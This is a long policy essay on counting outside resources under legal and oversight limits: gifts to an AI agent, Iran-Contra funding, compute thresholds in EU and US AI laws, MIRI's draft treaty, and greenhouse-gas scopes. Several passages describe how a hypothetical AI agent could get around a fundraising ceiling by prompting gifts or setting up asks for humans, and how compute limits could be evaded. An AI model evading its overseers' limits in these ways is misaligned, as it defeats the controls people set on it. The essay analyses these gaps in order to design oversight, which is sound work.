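A ban on asking for money is the easiest rule to check, because a reviewer can read the outgoing messages. Lawmakers have tried similar bans on officials who ask outsiders for money. Such a ban would have covered the list of needs that the bot gave Andreessen, but probably not the GOAT, since a user invited the bot to post an address. It also fails when an agent publishes something that leads people to give. If the clinic's agent posts an accurate article about the village's dry wells, without any appeal, and readers send $40,000, the agent has asked for nothing. A strict ban could also stop the agent from asking a neighbour to lend a ladder.

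The $40,000 would count toward a cap on gifts, whatever the reason it was given. But anyone can send tokens to a public wallet without the owner's consent, so a stranger could push a plan over its cap and halt it. A cap on the amount from each donor would avoid that, but it would not limit the total from thousands of small gifts from different donors.

Another rule would require the AI system to tell donors that they are giving to an AI, who controls the money, and what ceiling applies. That would protect donors from deception but wouldn't limit the total the system receives. If Protos is right, Andreessen understood the arrangement, so a rule that exempted gifts from informed donors would have counted none of his $50,000. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

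Counting gifts at market value works well for a $25,000 pump but badly for GOAT. Under a $500,000 ceiling, the bot's GOAT would have been over the limit on 20 October, under it the next day because of a typo, and over it again by 25 October. A reviewer could fix the value on the day a gift arrives, but CoinGape valued the bot's GOAT at $20,000 initially and over $500,000 later, so the ledger would have recorded a small fraction of what the bot might have sold it for. The quoted price can also overstate what the bot would receive, because selling a large holding tends to push the price down.

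The article about the wells needs a separate rule. One option is to start counting once the first donations arrive, since the reviewer can then decide whether to leave the article up. For Truth Terminal, this rule would exclude the joke about an imaginary species but count what came in after the endorsement. The rule would miss the first wave of gifts, which may be the largest.

For money and tokens, I expect a holding account to work better than any of these rules. All outside contributions go into an account that the AI can't spend from, and whatever the reviewer releases counts towards the ceiling at the price it sold for. Nobody has to decide whether a gift was induced, and unwanted gifts can't halt the plan. Ayrey's control of the wallet came close to this, although he was the bot's creator and not an independent reviewer, and he has since set up a foundation to own it. The ceiling would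 still not count help from people who send nothing to the account, such as the clinic's volunteers or the stranger who created GOAT.

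## Iran-Contra: outside money after Congress cut off funds

In the mid-1980s, Reagan administration officials kept supplying weapons to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, after Congress had stopped paying for them. The officials raised money from other governments and private donors and diverted profits from secretly selling arms to Iran. Much of the money went straight to the Contras' bank accounts, so even someone closely watching the government's accounts would have missed it.

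### A $24 million ceiling, then a ban

The CIA began supporting the Contras in 1981. By late 1983 the House of Representatives wanted to end the support and the Senate wanted to continue it, so they compromised on a ceiling. Section 108 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1984* (1983) allowed "not more than $24,000,000 of the funds available to" the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" to go towards "supporting, directly or indirectly, military or paramilitary operations in Nicaragua".

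The ceiling was hard to enforce even inside one agency. According to the congressional investigators' report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the CIA reportedly did not count the $1.2 million cost of a ship used in mining Nicaragua's harbours against the ceiling, and charged it to its general operating budget instead. The $24 million ran out around June 1984. By then the press had revealed the mining, and support in Congress had collapsed.

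In October 1984 Congress replaced the ceiling with a ban. The new law, known as the Boland Amendment after Representative Edward Boland, kept almost the same wording but began "no funds available to". Boland told the House that the ban covered salaries, support costs and equipment that an agency had acquired for free. Congress approved $27 million of non-military aid in August 1985 but did not approve weapons again until October 1986.

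The CIA complied with the ban at first, and its headquarters ordered field stations to stop supporting the Contras. But Reagan had told his staff to keep the Contras together "body and soul", and the job of supporting them moved to the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), a White House advisory body, where Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North ran it.

### Where the money came from

Two investigations traced the money. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) held public hearings and reported within a year. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel in charge of the criminal cases, set out his evidence in *The Operational Conspiracy*, part of his final report.

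| Source | Amount | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $32 million | Went to the Contras, who spent part of it on arms from North's associates |
| Taiwan | $2 million | Went to Swiss accounts that North's associates held |
| Brunei | $10 million | Went astray, apparently because North's secretary mistyped the account number |
| Private American donors | $2.7 million (committees) or $3.3 million (Walsh) | Went to a Contra leader and to North's associates |
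| Iranian arms buyers | About $30 million, of which the US government received $12.2 million | At least $3.6 million paid for flying supplies to the Contras |

Excluding the Brunei money, this comes to at least $40 million for the Contras, well above the old ceiling of $24 million. Some of it came before the ban, as the Saudis had begun paying $1 million a month in the summer of 1984.

North's associates were Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and Albert Hakim, a businessman. Their organisation, which Secord later called "the Enterprise", had its own aircraft, ship and airfield. In February 1986 it received $10 million for 1,000 anti-tank missiles bound for Iran, paid the CIA $3.7 million for them, spent about $800,000 on transport and other costs, and kept the remaining $5.5 million.

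The Enterprise took in nearly $48 million and spent almost $35.8 million, according to *Iran-Contra Affair*. The Independent Counsel records North's testimony that William Casey, the CIA's director, wanted a permanent organisation that was "independent of appropriated monies". Officials could therefore draw on the unspent balance later, and Congress had no say in how they used it. Nobody audited the spending, and about $16,000 went on a security system for North's house.

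The foreign gifts may not have been free. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, testified that every country sees a benefit in ingratiating itself with the United States. North proposed rewarding one Central American country with foreign aid for helping with arms shipments. If donors expect something in return, accepting a gift can commit the government to later spending from its own budget.

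### Whether the ban reached outside money

The argument that the Boland laws did not cover outside money starts from their wording. According to a memorandum in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* folder, from the files of White House counsel Arthur Culvahouse, the laws restricted "funds" and not conduct. On this view, Saudi money in a Contra bank account was never available to the CIA or any other agency. Congress also knew that outsiders were helping. In the debate on the ban, Senator Ted Stevens said the Contras were already living on assistance from elsewhere in the world, and he expected more.

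Congress showed in 1985 that it could write rules about outside help. In August it barred the government from making aid to a country conditional on that country helping the Contras. In December it confirmed that the State Department could ask others for humanitarian aid. The White House memorandum points out that the December law did not prohibit other agencies from asking for other kinds of help.

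The committees' majority concluded that the ban did apply. Langhorne Motley, an assistant secretary of state, had assured Congress that the administration was not soliciting money from other countries, and conceded that the Boland Amendment prohibited doing so. When Senator Patrick Leahy asked in late 1985 whether the next version of the law would stop the NSC from soliciting, Representative Lee Hamilton said yes. Boland had also described the earlier $24 million ceiling as a cap on funding "from whatever source". This is weaker evidence, because he was discussing the CIA's reserve fund and may have meant only government accounts.

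The majority also appealed to the Constitution, under which the government may spend only what Congress appropriates. According to excerpts in the Reagan Library, the majority thought that using money Congress had denied was "far more basic than a violation of the Boland Amendment". The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that eight of the committees' eleven Republicans signed a minority report arguing that the administration had been in "substantial compliance with the law". The minority regarded much of what officials did as diplomacy, which they believed Congress had no power to limit.

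On the wording alone, the narrow reading is reasonable for money that a foreign government paid directly to the Contras. It is much weaker for the arms sales. The missiles belonged to the US government, so the committees treated the profits from selling them as government funds that officials could not give to the Contras.

No court settled the question. Walsh charged North and three others with conspiring to defraud the United States, mainly by hiding the operation from Congress. The judge ruled that the alleged conduct would be a crime, but Walsh had to drop the charge because the administration refused to release classified information needed for the trial. The ban itself carried no criminal penalty. North and his superior, John Poindexter, were convicted of other offences, but appeal courts overturned the verdicts because testimony they had given Congress under immunity might have influenced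 the trials. Walsh found that Reagan knew of and encouraged some of the outside fundraising, but found no prosecutable evidence that he had authorised the illegal parts.

### Officials' time and influence

Even if the donations fell outside the ban, officials had used public resources to get and spend them. North briefed potential donors in government offices, describing particular weapons and what they cost. Carl Channell, a private fundraiser, then asked the donors to pay. Large contributors could be photographed with Reagan. In Costa Rica, the US ambassador and the CIA's station chief helped arrange a secret airstrip. North's network communicated through encryption devices from the National Security Agency.

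All these officials drew government salaries. When investigators asked North whether he knew that the ban included salaries, he replied, "No - not mine." But his pay came from the Defense Department, which the ban named. A White House oversight board wrote the one legal opinion in the administration's favour. The board concluded that the ban did not cover the NSC staff, but acknowledged that North might be subject to it if the Defense Department paid him.

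Counting salaries matters a great deal when the limit is zero, because a single hour of paid work breaks it. Under a $24 million ceiling, counting them would have made almost no difference, since a lieutenant colonel's annual pay was well under 1% of that sum, while a few meetings brought in millions. The donors responded to access to the president and the goodwill of the United States, and there is no obvious way to put a dollar value on either.

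### Older rules against topping up a budget

Federal law already limited agencies' use of outside money through the augmentation doctrine, which bars an agency from adding to the budget Congress gave it unless a law allows it to. For example, if Congress gives a parks agency $10 million and a company donates another $2 million, the agency needs a law allowing it to accept gifts before it can spend the full $12 million. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, applies the doctrine when it reviews their spending.

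The doctrine rests partly on a statute, first passed in 1849, that requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury. Only Congress can then release it. The Antideficiency Act, also from the nineteenth century, forbids officials to spend or promise more than Congress has appropriated, or to accept unpaid work except in emergencies that threaten life or property. A deliberate violation can bring up to two years in prison, though no one is known to have been prosecuted for one. Together, these rules cover borrowing, gifts and volunteers, as long as the help goes to an agency.

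The Antideficiency Act limits spending to what Congress has appropriated, but most of the money spent in the Iran-Contra affair never came from an appropriation. The Saudis paid the Contras, and later donors paid the Enterprise, so officials could claim that they had received nothing for the government. Auditors who examined the agencies' books would have found little out of place. Even the arms sales would have looked normal in the CIA's records, which would have shown a payment for the missiles but not that the buyers had paid nearly three times as much.

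Rules that depend on disclosure also failed, because the officials lied. When congressional committees asked about press reports of North's activities in 1985, McFarlane assured them that his staff was obeying both the letter and the spirit of the law. Poindexter repeated the assurance a year later.

### What Congress passed afterwards

The committees wanted presidents to approve every covert action in writing, whatever the source of the money. They also wanted the definition of covert action to include any request that a foreign country or private citizen carry one out for the United States.

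In November 1989 Congress passed a State Department bill with a section, championed by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, that would have made it a crime for officials to solicit or divert funds for activities that Congress had barred the government from assisting. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill, objecting that the section would expose ordinary diplomacy to criminal investigation. Congress passed the bill again early in 1990 without that section.

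Bush did sign a narrower rule that month as part of a foreign aid law. It bars the United States from giving aid to a government or person in exchange for the recipient doing something that American law expressly forbids American officials to do. The same law protects officials' freedom to express their views to anyone.

In 1990 Congress passed an intelligence bill that counted a request to a foreign government or private citizen as a covert action. Bush refused to sign it, partly because it was unclear when a conversation with a foreign official would become a request. The version he signed in August 1991 left out that provision. It requires the president to approve covert actions by any agency in writing and to state whether an outside party will help pay for them or take a significant part in them. The requirement applies to money "otherwise available" to an agency as well as to appropriations,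 which closes one of the gaps in the Boland wording.

The surviving laws therefore prohibit a bargain and require disclosure, but they contain no general ban on asking for money. If a friendly government paid for a covert action today in the hope of goodwill, with no explicit exchange, the aid law would probably not stop it, but the president would still have to tell the intelligence committees about the payment.

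### Recent disputes over outside money

Lawyers still argue about money that bypasses the Treasury. A company that settles a pollution case sometimes agrees to fund an environmental project, such as cleaner school buses, in return for a smaller fine. In 2020 the Justice Department stopped including such projects in its settlements, arguing that they diverted money that belonged in the Treasury. The next administration allowed them again, but in 2025 the department reinstated restrictions on settlement payments to third parties.

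A more direct test came during the government shutdown of October 2025, when Congress had not passed the appropriations that normally pay the armed forces. The Defense Department accepted $130 million from a private donor on condition that it go towards service members' pay and benefits, about $100 for each of the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty. The department relied on its general authority to accept gifts. Critics said this authority mainly covers institutions such as schools, hospitals and museums, and help for the wounded and bereaved families, and that using the gift for ordinary pay could violate the Antideficiency Act.

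The critics have the better argument on the wording, since Congress funds pay through appropriations. But the gift was far easier to scrutinise than the Saudi money, because the department announced it and its amount.

Congress found a better arrangement for outside money in 1990, when allies offered to help pay for the Gulf War. Tens of billions of dollars from the allies went into a special Treasury account, and the Defense Department could spend the money only after Congress voted to release it. This account resembles the holding account suggested for gifts to an AI system, with Congress as the reviewer.

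### Asking, accepting and detecting in an AI plan

Suppose the clinic forbids its AI agent to ask for money. The agent could still do what North did and describe the pump and its price to a wealthy visitor just before a human fundraiser asks for a donation. The rule would have to cover requests that the agent sets up for someone else to make. Bush's objection then applies, because the agent also has ordinary reasons to tell people what a pump costs. But the objection has less force here, because a diplomat who misjudges a criminal law may go to prison, whereas an agent that misjudges the clinic's rule only has to wait for the manager to check a message.

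A rule on accepting money has to cover more than the clinic's own accounts. North personally approved the purchase of a $250,000 aircraft with money from a Swiss account that was not in his name. A rule that counts whatever others spend at the agent's direction would cover an arrangement like the Enterprise. But until mid-1985 the Contras held the Saudi money themselves and chose which weapons to buy, so that rule would have missed much of the $32 million. A rule on asking for help might have covered it, although officials could have replied that they had only welcomed an offer. The clinic would need both rules, and the rule on asking should require the agent to report any offer of help before encouraging it.

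Neither rule helps if the clinic relies on the agent to report breaches. Congress mostly asked the officials, rather than the donors, bankers, arms dealers and pilots who could have contradicted them. The operation began to unravel in October 1986, when Nicaraguan forces shot down one of its cargo planes and a surviving crew member talked. The following month, Justice Department staff found a memorandum about the diversion that North had not shredded.

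Congress's one clue throughout was that the Contras kept receiving weapons although their American budget for weapons was zero. The clue was ambiguous, since foreign governments could have been helping without encouragement from Washington. The clinic could follow up a similar clue more easily. If a $25,000 pump is in the yard and the ledger shows only $8,000 of spending, the manager can call the manufacturer on the delivery note and ask who paid for the pump and who first got in touch.

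## Counting other people's computing in AI training thresholds

The EU and two American states use the amount of computing that went into training an AI model to decide which developers must follow extra safety rules. Their lawyers have to decide whether to count computing that somebody else did. A developer can benefit from such computing by buying text that another company's model wrote, starting from a model that others trained, or training on the answers of a rival's chatbot. The same model's total can differ by a factor of ten depending on which of these a rule includes.

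The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication, and the thresholds are 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. A developer that crosses a threshold may keep training as long as it carries out the duties that follow, such as assessing the model for serious risks, so the thresholds are not ceilings. But those duties cost money, so developers have some reason to stay below the threshold, and a gap in the definition matters much as it would for a ceiling.

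### What counts under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its cumulative training computing exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much computing. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

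The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which operations count toward the total. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The general rule is to count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table gives the main examples. Synthetic data is material that an AI model generates for training, weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and distillation means training one model on another's outputs.

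| Developers should count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests that only measure the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples they throw away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training any model whose weights they merged into the new one or started from | Training a "parent" model that they used for distillation |
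| Anything else that directly adjusts the model's weights | Research and failed experiments that only taught their staff something |

If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts toward the threshold. The European Commission acknowledged in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) that developers who buy synthetic data, or generate it with somebody else's model, may not know how many samples the seller rejected. It proposed to accept reasonable estimates. The final guidelines allow any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

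The exemption for public synthetic data is practical, because a developer that collects text from the web can't tell which pages an AI wrote. But a developer could lower its total by publishing its own synthetic data and then not counting the computing used to generate it. That would give the data to competitors, which probably discourages most companies.

The Commission doesn't explain why it left out parent models, and the omission is odd given its rule on weights. A rival's training run goes into the total if a developer builds a model from the rival's published weights, but not if the developer trains on the rival model's answers, even though the new model may end up with many of the same abilities. The difference is smaller when one company makes both models, because the Commission treats whatever a company develops from its own large training run as the same model. A smaller version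 that the company distils should therefore inherit the parent's duties.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, gives a different reading, in which the original model's computing counts when a developer distils it. This fits the treatment of a company's own models but is hard to reconcile with the list of exclusions, which covers all parent models.

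### Modifying somebody else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computing. If the original took 5×10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be about 1.7×10²⁵. A company that uses 6×10²⁴ operations to modify it, or 12% of the original, would take on no new duties as a provider.

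If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model drops to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3×10²⁴. The same modification would then make the company a provider with systemic-risk duties, so it has a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, though the developer may have no reason to share it.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rule is meant to exempt most people who fine-tune models, and those it covers need only document their own changes and new training data. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily must also assess its risks. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

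The rule applies to each modifier separately. If three unrelated companies changed a public model in turn, each adding 30% to its training computing, they could roughly double the total without any of them becoming a provider. The exemption wouldn't apply if the original developer had arranged the changes, because it excludes anyone acting on that developer's behalf.

### Enforcement in the EU

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only about two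 months, too short a time to show how it will treat a developer that reports a total just under the threshold.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the total covers the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modification. A developer that uses 9×10²⁵ operations in initial training and another 2×10²⁵ in fine-tuning has therefore crossed the threshold.

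The law's heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to large developers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the test is annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of affiliates. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines an affiliate by control, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", so a rich company can't avoid the duties by training its models through a small subsidiary. But the affiliates rule concerns revenue and does not add up the computing of several companies.

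New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, at first took a different approach. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing to train, along with models distilled from them. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a distilled model counted only if the distillation itself used more than $5 million of computing. The developer needed to know only that the parent was a frontier model and what the distillation had cost, and did not have to add the parent's operations to the total.

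This avoided double counting, but distillation is attractive largely because it is cheap. A developer that spent $4 million learning from a frontier model would not have been covered, however capable the resulting model. The definition also covered training on the larger model's output without setting a minimum amount.

Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that dropped the clause. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California on computing and revenue, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to exceed the threshold, and "person" includes a group acting in concert. Two companies that split a training run between them might therefore count as one developer,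 but a company whose chatbot a rival secretly copies is not acting in concert with that rival.

### One model, three totals

Suppose a developer uses 6×10²⁴ operations to train a model and another 3×10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data. The developer also trains the model on answers from a rival's chatbot, which took the rival 5×10²⁵ operations to train. Generating those answers took the rival's computers about 2×10²² operations. The EU would count these operations, but they are too few to change the rounded totals below.

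| Computing included | Total | Who counts this way |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own training | 6×10²⁴ | California and New York, on the plainest reading, and the EU for its lower threshold of 10²³ |
| Its own training and the synthetic data | 9×10²⁴ | The EU for its systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ |
| Its own training, the synthetic data and the rival's training | 5.9×10²⁵ | No law now in force |

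In the EU, the developer ends up 10% below the systemic-risk threshold. Because the Commission tolerates errors of up to 30%, the developer could honestly report 9×10²⁴ when the true total is 1.1×10²⁵. It would still have the basic duties of a general-purpose provider, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data, since 6×10²⁴ is far above 10²³. Adding the rival's training run would bring the total to almost six times the systemic-risk threshold.

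None of the three totals reaches 10²⁶, so the model falls outside both state laws whichever total a court used. If every number were ten times larger, the developer's own training and synthetic data would come to 9×10²⁵, still below the threshold, and only counting the rival's run would push the total above it. New York's original clause would probably have covered that larger model, because the rival's chatbot would itself have been a frontier model. It would not have covered the smaller model, because 5×10²⁵ operations are too few to make the rival's chatbot a frontier model.

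### Checking the total

All of these rules start with the developer's own figure. In the EU, a developer must estimate its total before the main training run and track it afterwards. If it expects to reach 10²⁵, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the number and how it was calculated. A developer with a lower figure sends no notification, so the Commission has nothing to examine unless it asks.

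The New York law requires even less. A developer's public report on a new model must list details such as the languages it supports and its intended uses, but need not state how much computing was used to train it. The original Act would also have required a yearly independent audit of large developers, but the amendment removed that requirement.

Records of chip use are the most direct evidence. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved:

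C = N × L × H × U

One estimate of a model's training compute assumes 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation, which gives about 6.5×10²³ operations. At the same speed and utilisation, reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 2,600 chips running for 90 days.

Utilisation is the easiest number to get wrong. A developer that assumes 35% when its chips achieved 50% will report a total 30% too low. Chip records also don't show why a chip was running, which matters because a developer may leave out research experiments but not training. An auditor would have to check how the developer sorted its jobs, relying mostly on the developer's own evidence. Logs from a developer's own data centre omit machines it rented elsewhere.

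Cloud companies can fill part of that gap, because they know how many chips each customer rented and for how long. They usually don't know what the chips computed, and a customer can divide its work among several cloud companies, much as Archegos divided its trades among banks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

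Outsiders can also estimate a total if developers publish the necessary details. For many language models, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens is a good approximation. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 9×10²⁴ operations. The Commission used this formula, along with published chip-hours, to estimate the computing behind eight small models, and got figures from 7.5×10²² to 6.5×10²³. Such estimates leave out private synthetic data and any model that served as a teacher.

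For teacher models, whose output is used to train other models, the most useful check in the EU is a separate disclosure rule. Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* reports that developers must state whether they used synthetic data from other AI models and, if so, name those models. A regulator could learn that a model was trained on the output of a rival's chatbot, even though the computing total doesn't count that chatbot. But this too is self-reported, and a developer that broke the rival's terms of service would have good reason to leave the name out.

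### The dispute over Claude's answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It said they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for about 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic competes with these companies and outsiders can't examine its logs, so the numbers should be read with some caution, but they still help show what a computing threshold would count.

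If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens and each token took Claude 10¹² operations (both guesses), the 16 million exchanges would have taken about 3×10²² operations, or 0.3% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Even if that total is ten times too low, the answers would use only about 3% of the threshold. The computing used to train Claude, which made the answers valuable, would not count.

But adding all of Claude's training to each company's total would go too far in the other direction. On the same guesses, the exchanges amount to about 32 billion tokens, while the Commission's examples include a small model that trained on 36 trillion, more than a thousand times as many. Developers tend to use another model's answers late in training, when a small amount of good material can make a large difference, but a company that collected 150,000 answers has acquired far less than the whole of Claude. If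 100 developers each did so, counting the full run for each would record the same computing 100 times. And companies rarely publish how much computing their commercial models used, so most developers who train on another model's answers couldn't add that model's total even if a law required it.

In this case, Anthropic could see the questions but not the training runs that used the answers. A regulator with access to the Chinese companies' chips would have seen the training runs but could not have told from the chips alone where the data came from. Detecting distillation reliably would require both sets of records, or a training-data summary that names the source.

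Since no operation count handles this well, testing what the finished model can do seems better. The Commission's power to designate a model based on its capabilities allows for that, but only if someone notices the model. When an AI plan involves training a model, a reviewer can more simply ask that the plan name every outside model it will learn from and state how many answers it will collect. A gateway can then enforce that number as a limit.

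### A ceiling on training: MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a limit that developers could not cross at all. They work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make them safe.

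The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4×10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5×10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the ceiling would rule out training either model again, though people could keep using existing models. They admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they chose a low number because setting it too high could be disastrous.

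Governments would enforce the ceiling by monitoring chips instead of relying on a developer's accounts. They would find existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and send inspectors to check whether chips are training new models or running old ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Renting machines would not help a developer get around the limit, because the rented chips would be inspected too.

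Under the Commission's assumptions about speed and utilisation, 16 of these chips would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. A small private cluster could therefore exceed the approval threshold quickly without an inspector noticing, but would need years to reach the level at which the ban applies.

Splitting a training run into stages wouldn't get a developer around the limit, which applies to the total number of operations in training. Splitting it across sites is a more serious threat, because fifty sites with 16 chips each could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month without any site holding more chips than allowed. The run would still be illegal, and the developer would have to acquire 800 chips, worth about $25 million, without being detected by the tracking system or reported by an informant. Connections between distant sites are also much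 slower than those inside a data centre. The treaty would prohibit research that undermines verification, which would presumably include work on better ways to train across scattered machines.

Distillation would be harder to exclude, because existing models would remain available and some of them took far more than 10²⁴ operations to train. A developer could train a student model on those models' answers and stay within the limit. This seems a smaller problem for the treaty than for a disclosure law, because the treaty aims to stop AI from going beyond what exists, and a student mostly recovers abilities its teacher already has. Inspectors would also check that runs above 10²² operations use only approved methods.

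The main objection is that a fixed number of operations can train a more capable model every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. After four years at that rate, a training run at the ceiling would match one that takes 8×10²⁵ operations today. Eventually even ordinary consumer computers might be enough, and the group thinks monitoring those would be wrong even if it worked.

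They propose restricting research on better training methods, which they concede is controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that few people can do such work, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers could detect violations. That looks much less reliable than counting chips, because a good idea can be written in a notebook. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven on its own. A different approach to AI might need so little computing that the ceiling would not restrain it.

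Critics may also worry about the surveillance involved. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and suggest narrow legal powers and international control. They think the present course is worse, because a single company or a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is only as convincing as the claim that superintelligence is close, and experts disagree widely about that. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government is currently worried enough to sign, and propose starting with transparency measures.

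Even with perfect monitoring, a country could openly leave the treaty and start training on chips it already has. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries perhaps a decade or more of warning. Scher and colleagues decided against that because people would lose the AI services they use now. Their plan relies instead on the threat of sanctions, or of stronger action, to deter a country from leaving the treaty to train AI.

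## Greenhouse gas accounts: indirect use of energy and materials

Climate accountants had to decide how much of other firms' activity to count as a company's own long before lawmakers faced that question about AI training. Most of them use the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a set of standards from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Kitco (2026) reports that 97% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index use it. The GHG Protocol counts greenhouse gases rather than energy or materials, but its designers had to decide who is responsible for the fuel a supplier burns. Anyone who wants to limit a plan's upstream use has to make the same decision.

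### Three scopes and 15 categories

Under the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, a company sorts its emissions into three scopes.

| Scope | What it covers | Example for a company that runs data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources the company owns or controls | Diesel burned in its backup generators |
| 2 | Generation of the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys | Gas burned at the power station that supplies it |
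| 3 | Everything else in its value chain | Energy and chemicals that suppliers used to make its servers |

Scope 3 has 15 categories. Eight are upstream, including purchased goods, equipment and buildings, incoming transport, business travel and commuting. Seven are downstream, including the company's investments and the processing, use and disposal of what it sells. In the pump example, the 500 kWh used on site would fall under scope 2 if the clinic bought it from the grid, and the 12,000 kWh used in factories would fall under scope 3.

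Companies must report scopes 1 and 2 under the GHG Protocol's main corporate standard, but scope 3 is optional. IT-Online's *Digital companies’ emission reductions lag climate commitments* (2026) summarises a UN-backed survey of 200 digital companies, which found that 81% reported scope 2 but only 47% reported every relevant part of scope 3. Scope 3 made up 76% of emissions among the companies that disclosed it.

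### Ownership or control

Before counting emissions, a company has to decide which sites are its own. It can count a share of each site's emissions equal to its ownership stake, or all the emissions of sites it controls. Control can mean directing a site's financial policies or running its operations.

Suppose an AI company owns 40% of a data centre, and a partner owns the other 60% and runs it. The generators emit 100 tonnes. If both firms report by ownership share, they report 40 and 60 tonnes in scope 1. If both report by operational control, they report 0 and 100. But if the AI company uses operational control and the partner uses ownership share, they report only 60 tonnes between them, and if they swap methods they report 140. Scope 1 totals therefore add up only when every firm draws the boundary the same way. A GHG Protocol (2025) working group has considered dropping some of the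 options or requiring a single one.

Accounts based on operational control can also split one building's electricity between scopes. When Alphabet, Google's parent company, rents space in somebody else's data centre, it controls the servers but not the cooling, so it puts the servers' electricity in scope 2 and the electricity for cooling and lighting in scope 3. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Alphabet's 2025 figures describes this method.

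### A mine, a chip maker and a data centre

Suppose a mine sells all its metal to a chip maker, which sells all its chips to a data centre. Each firm generates its own power, so scope 2 is zero, and everything happens within a year. The mine emits 100 tonnes, the chip maker 200, and the data centre 50 from running the chips.

| Firm | Scope 1 | Scope 3, upstream | Scope 3, downstream | All scopes |
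|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 100 | 0 | 250 | 350 |
| Chip maker | 200 | 100 | 50 | 350 |
| Data centre | 50 | 300 | 0 | 350 |
| Sum | 350 | 400 | 300 | 1,050 |

The scope 1 column adds up to 350 tonnes, which is what the three firms emitted. The scope 3 columns add up to 700 because the mine's 100 tonnes appear in the accounts of both the chip maker and the data centre, and the other firms' emissions also appear twice.

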